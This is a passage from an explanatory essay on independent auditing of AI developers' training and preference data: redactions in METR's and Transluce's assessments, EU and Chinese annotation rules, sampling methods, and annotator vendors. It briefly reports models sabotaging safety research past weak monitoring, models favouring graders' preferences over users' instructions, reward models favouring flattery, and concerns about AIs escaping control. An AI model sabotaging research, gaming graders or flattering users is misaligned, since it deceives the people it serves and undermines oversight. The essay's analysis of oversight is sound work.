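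The next assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It had the right to redact any non-public information, which sounds broader than the predefined categories it had announced three weeks earlier.

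METR was able to list the kinds of important evidence it couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are but can't check whether that evidence supports the conclusions. An audit of training signals could easily have the same problem. A finding such as "the reward model favours flattery" means little without the size of the effect and the test that produced it, and a company might consider both confidential.

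Private access can still change an evaluator's mind. The unredacted risk report that METR reviewed in October contained examples of worrying behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitoring responded. According to 春夏冬, METR concluded from these examples that two ways of sabotaging safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. METR recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items.

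OpenAI's assessors also face restrictions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also publish a record of what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. This may be the most useful term for an auditor of preference data, because a refusal to share annotator guidelines would become public.

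### What the law makes checkable

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Under Annex XI, this documentation must cover how the provider obtained, selected and filtered its data, how it looked for biases, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". That phrase plausibly includes reward signals, but the annex doesn't mention preference labels or annotation guidelines. The public gets only a summary of the training content. Article 92 also allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

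The Act is more explicit about high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 10 covers annotation and labelling, and requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data are meant to measure. This resembles an audit's comparison of what was intended with what was rewarded. Annex IV requires a description of the labelling procedures, and Article 74 gives the authorities access to the training data. These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties usually won't cover a general chatbot.

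China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI services require providers that use annotation to write clear and workable rules, train their annotators and check a sample of the labels. If the authorities ask, providers must explain their annotation rules and the source, scale and type of their training data. A recommended but non-binding national standard, GB/T 45674-2025, took effect in November 2025 and sets security requirements for annotation tools, rules, staff and the checking of labels.

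An inspector can use these rules to establish that guidelines exist and that someone checked the labels, but will find it harder to establish that the guidelines reward the right thing. The sentence "If in doubt, choose the safer answer", which caused the trouble in the wasp nest example, would probably pass a security inspection. In both the EU and China, the authorities have a right to see the detailed records, but researchers and users do not.

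### Reasons for secrecy

Companies most often cite commercial value as their reason for withholding data and instructions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes training information as commercially sensitive and notes that some safety information could help malicious actors. Preference data is expensive, and a competitor with a copy could train on it directly. Casper and colleagues argued in 2023 that developers can often describe safety measures without giving away details a competitor could use, and can disclose the rest privately to auditors. This argument is stronger for some items than for others. A company could publish its rate of agreement between annotators without helping anyone copy its model, but the full set of preference pairs is valuable in itself.

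An auditor could answer many questions from a random sample, which would reveal much less of the data. Suppose an auditor receives 1,000 pairs from a dataset in which refusals distinguish the answers in 16% of pairs, as on Chatbot Arena. About 160 pairs in the sample would differ in this way, giving a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If refusals win 34.5% of the time, the auditor can be confident that the labels penalise them. For a feature that appears in only 1% of pairs, the auditor would have about ten examples and a margin of error of 31 points, so the same win rate would be inconclusive.

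To check for rare features, the developer could keep the data on its own computers and run the auditor's programs on all of it, releasing only the totals. The auditor would need assurance that this was the dataset used in training. The developer could, for example, record a cryptographic hash of the data when training begins, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.

Privacy is a stronger objection where the prompts come from real users. The ChatGPT conversations that contractors rate can include personal details, even after OpenAI filters them. Annotators' privacy matters too, because their labels may reveal their views on politics or religion. However, an auditor rarely needs names, and can test whether an annotator is consistent if each one has the same code in every record. Codes protect annotators less when the records also include age, country and occupation, so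 an auditor who wants to compare groups may have to work on the developer's premises.

Some rules also lose their value once people know them. OpenAI's reviewers aren't allowed to tell a colleague what made them suspect AI use, presumably because the colleague could then avoid detection. Models might exploit published rules as well. Apollo Research reports from its joint work with OpenAI that models increasingly favour graders' preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progresses. A rubric published online may end up in the next model's pretraining data and make those preferences easier to learn. This is a good reason to keep current rubrics and test questions from the public, but not from an auditor, and it hardly applies to rubrics the developer no longer uses.

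Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that private access is enough. She argues that methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control are not settled, so auditors have no agreed standard to apply. When companies report good results on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests. Methods for auditing preference data are no more settled. Estimates of the share of noisy labels in HH-RLHF vary widely even though anyone can download the dataset, and researchers discovered this because they could check each other's work. If the dataset had been private, readers would have had a single estimate and no way to know how much it depended on the method.

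The choice of auditor also matters. Anthropic believes evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture for similar work because the pooled or government funding it would prefer doesn't exist yet. It aims to have a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

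### The contractors in between

Even an auditor with full access to a developer's systems may lack important records, because developers often buy labels from vendors such as Mercor. The vendor may be the only one with records of who made each label, how long it took, what the annotator earned and whom it dismissed for breaking the rules. Without these records, an auditor can't calculate agreement for each annotator or test whether distressing work shifts people's judgements. Pay and conditions can be poor. Casper and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour for emotionally demanding work.

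Annotators typically sign confidentiality agreements, which helps explain why so much of what the public knows comes from leaks and anonymous interviews. The published terms for embedded evaluators cover conversations with a company's employees, but annotators are usually contracted by another company. A developer could close much of this gap when it buys the data, by requiring vendors to keep the records and allowing annotators to speak to auditors in confidence. Confidentiality matters because annotators are unlikely to admit to picking answers at random, as one person did to Cox, if the auditor reports names to the client.
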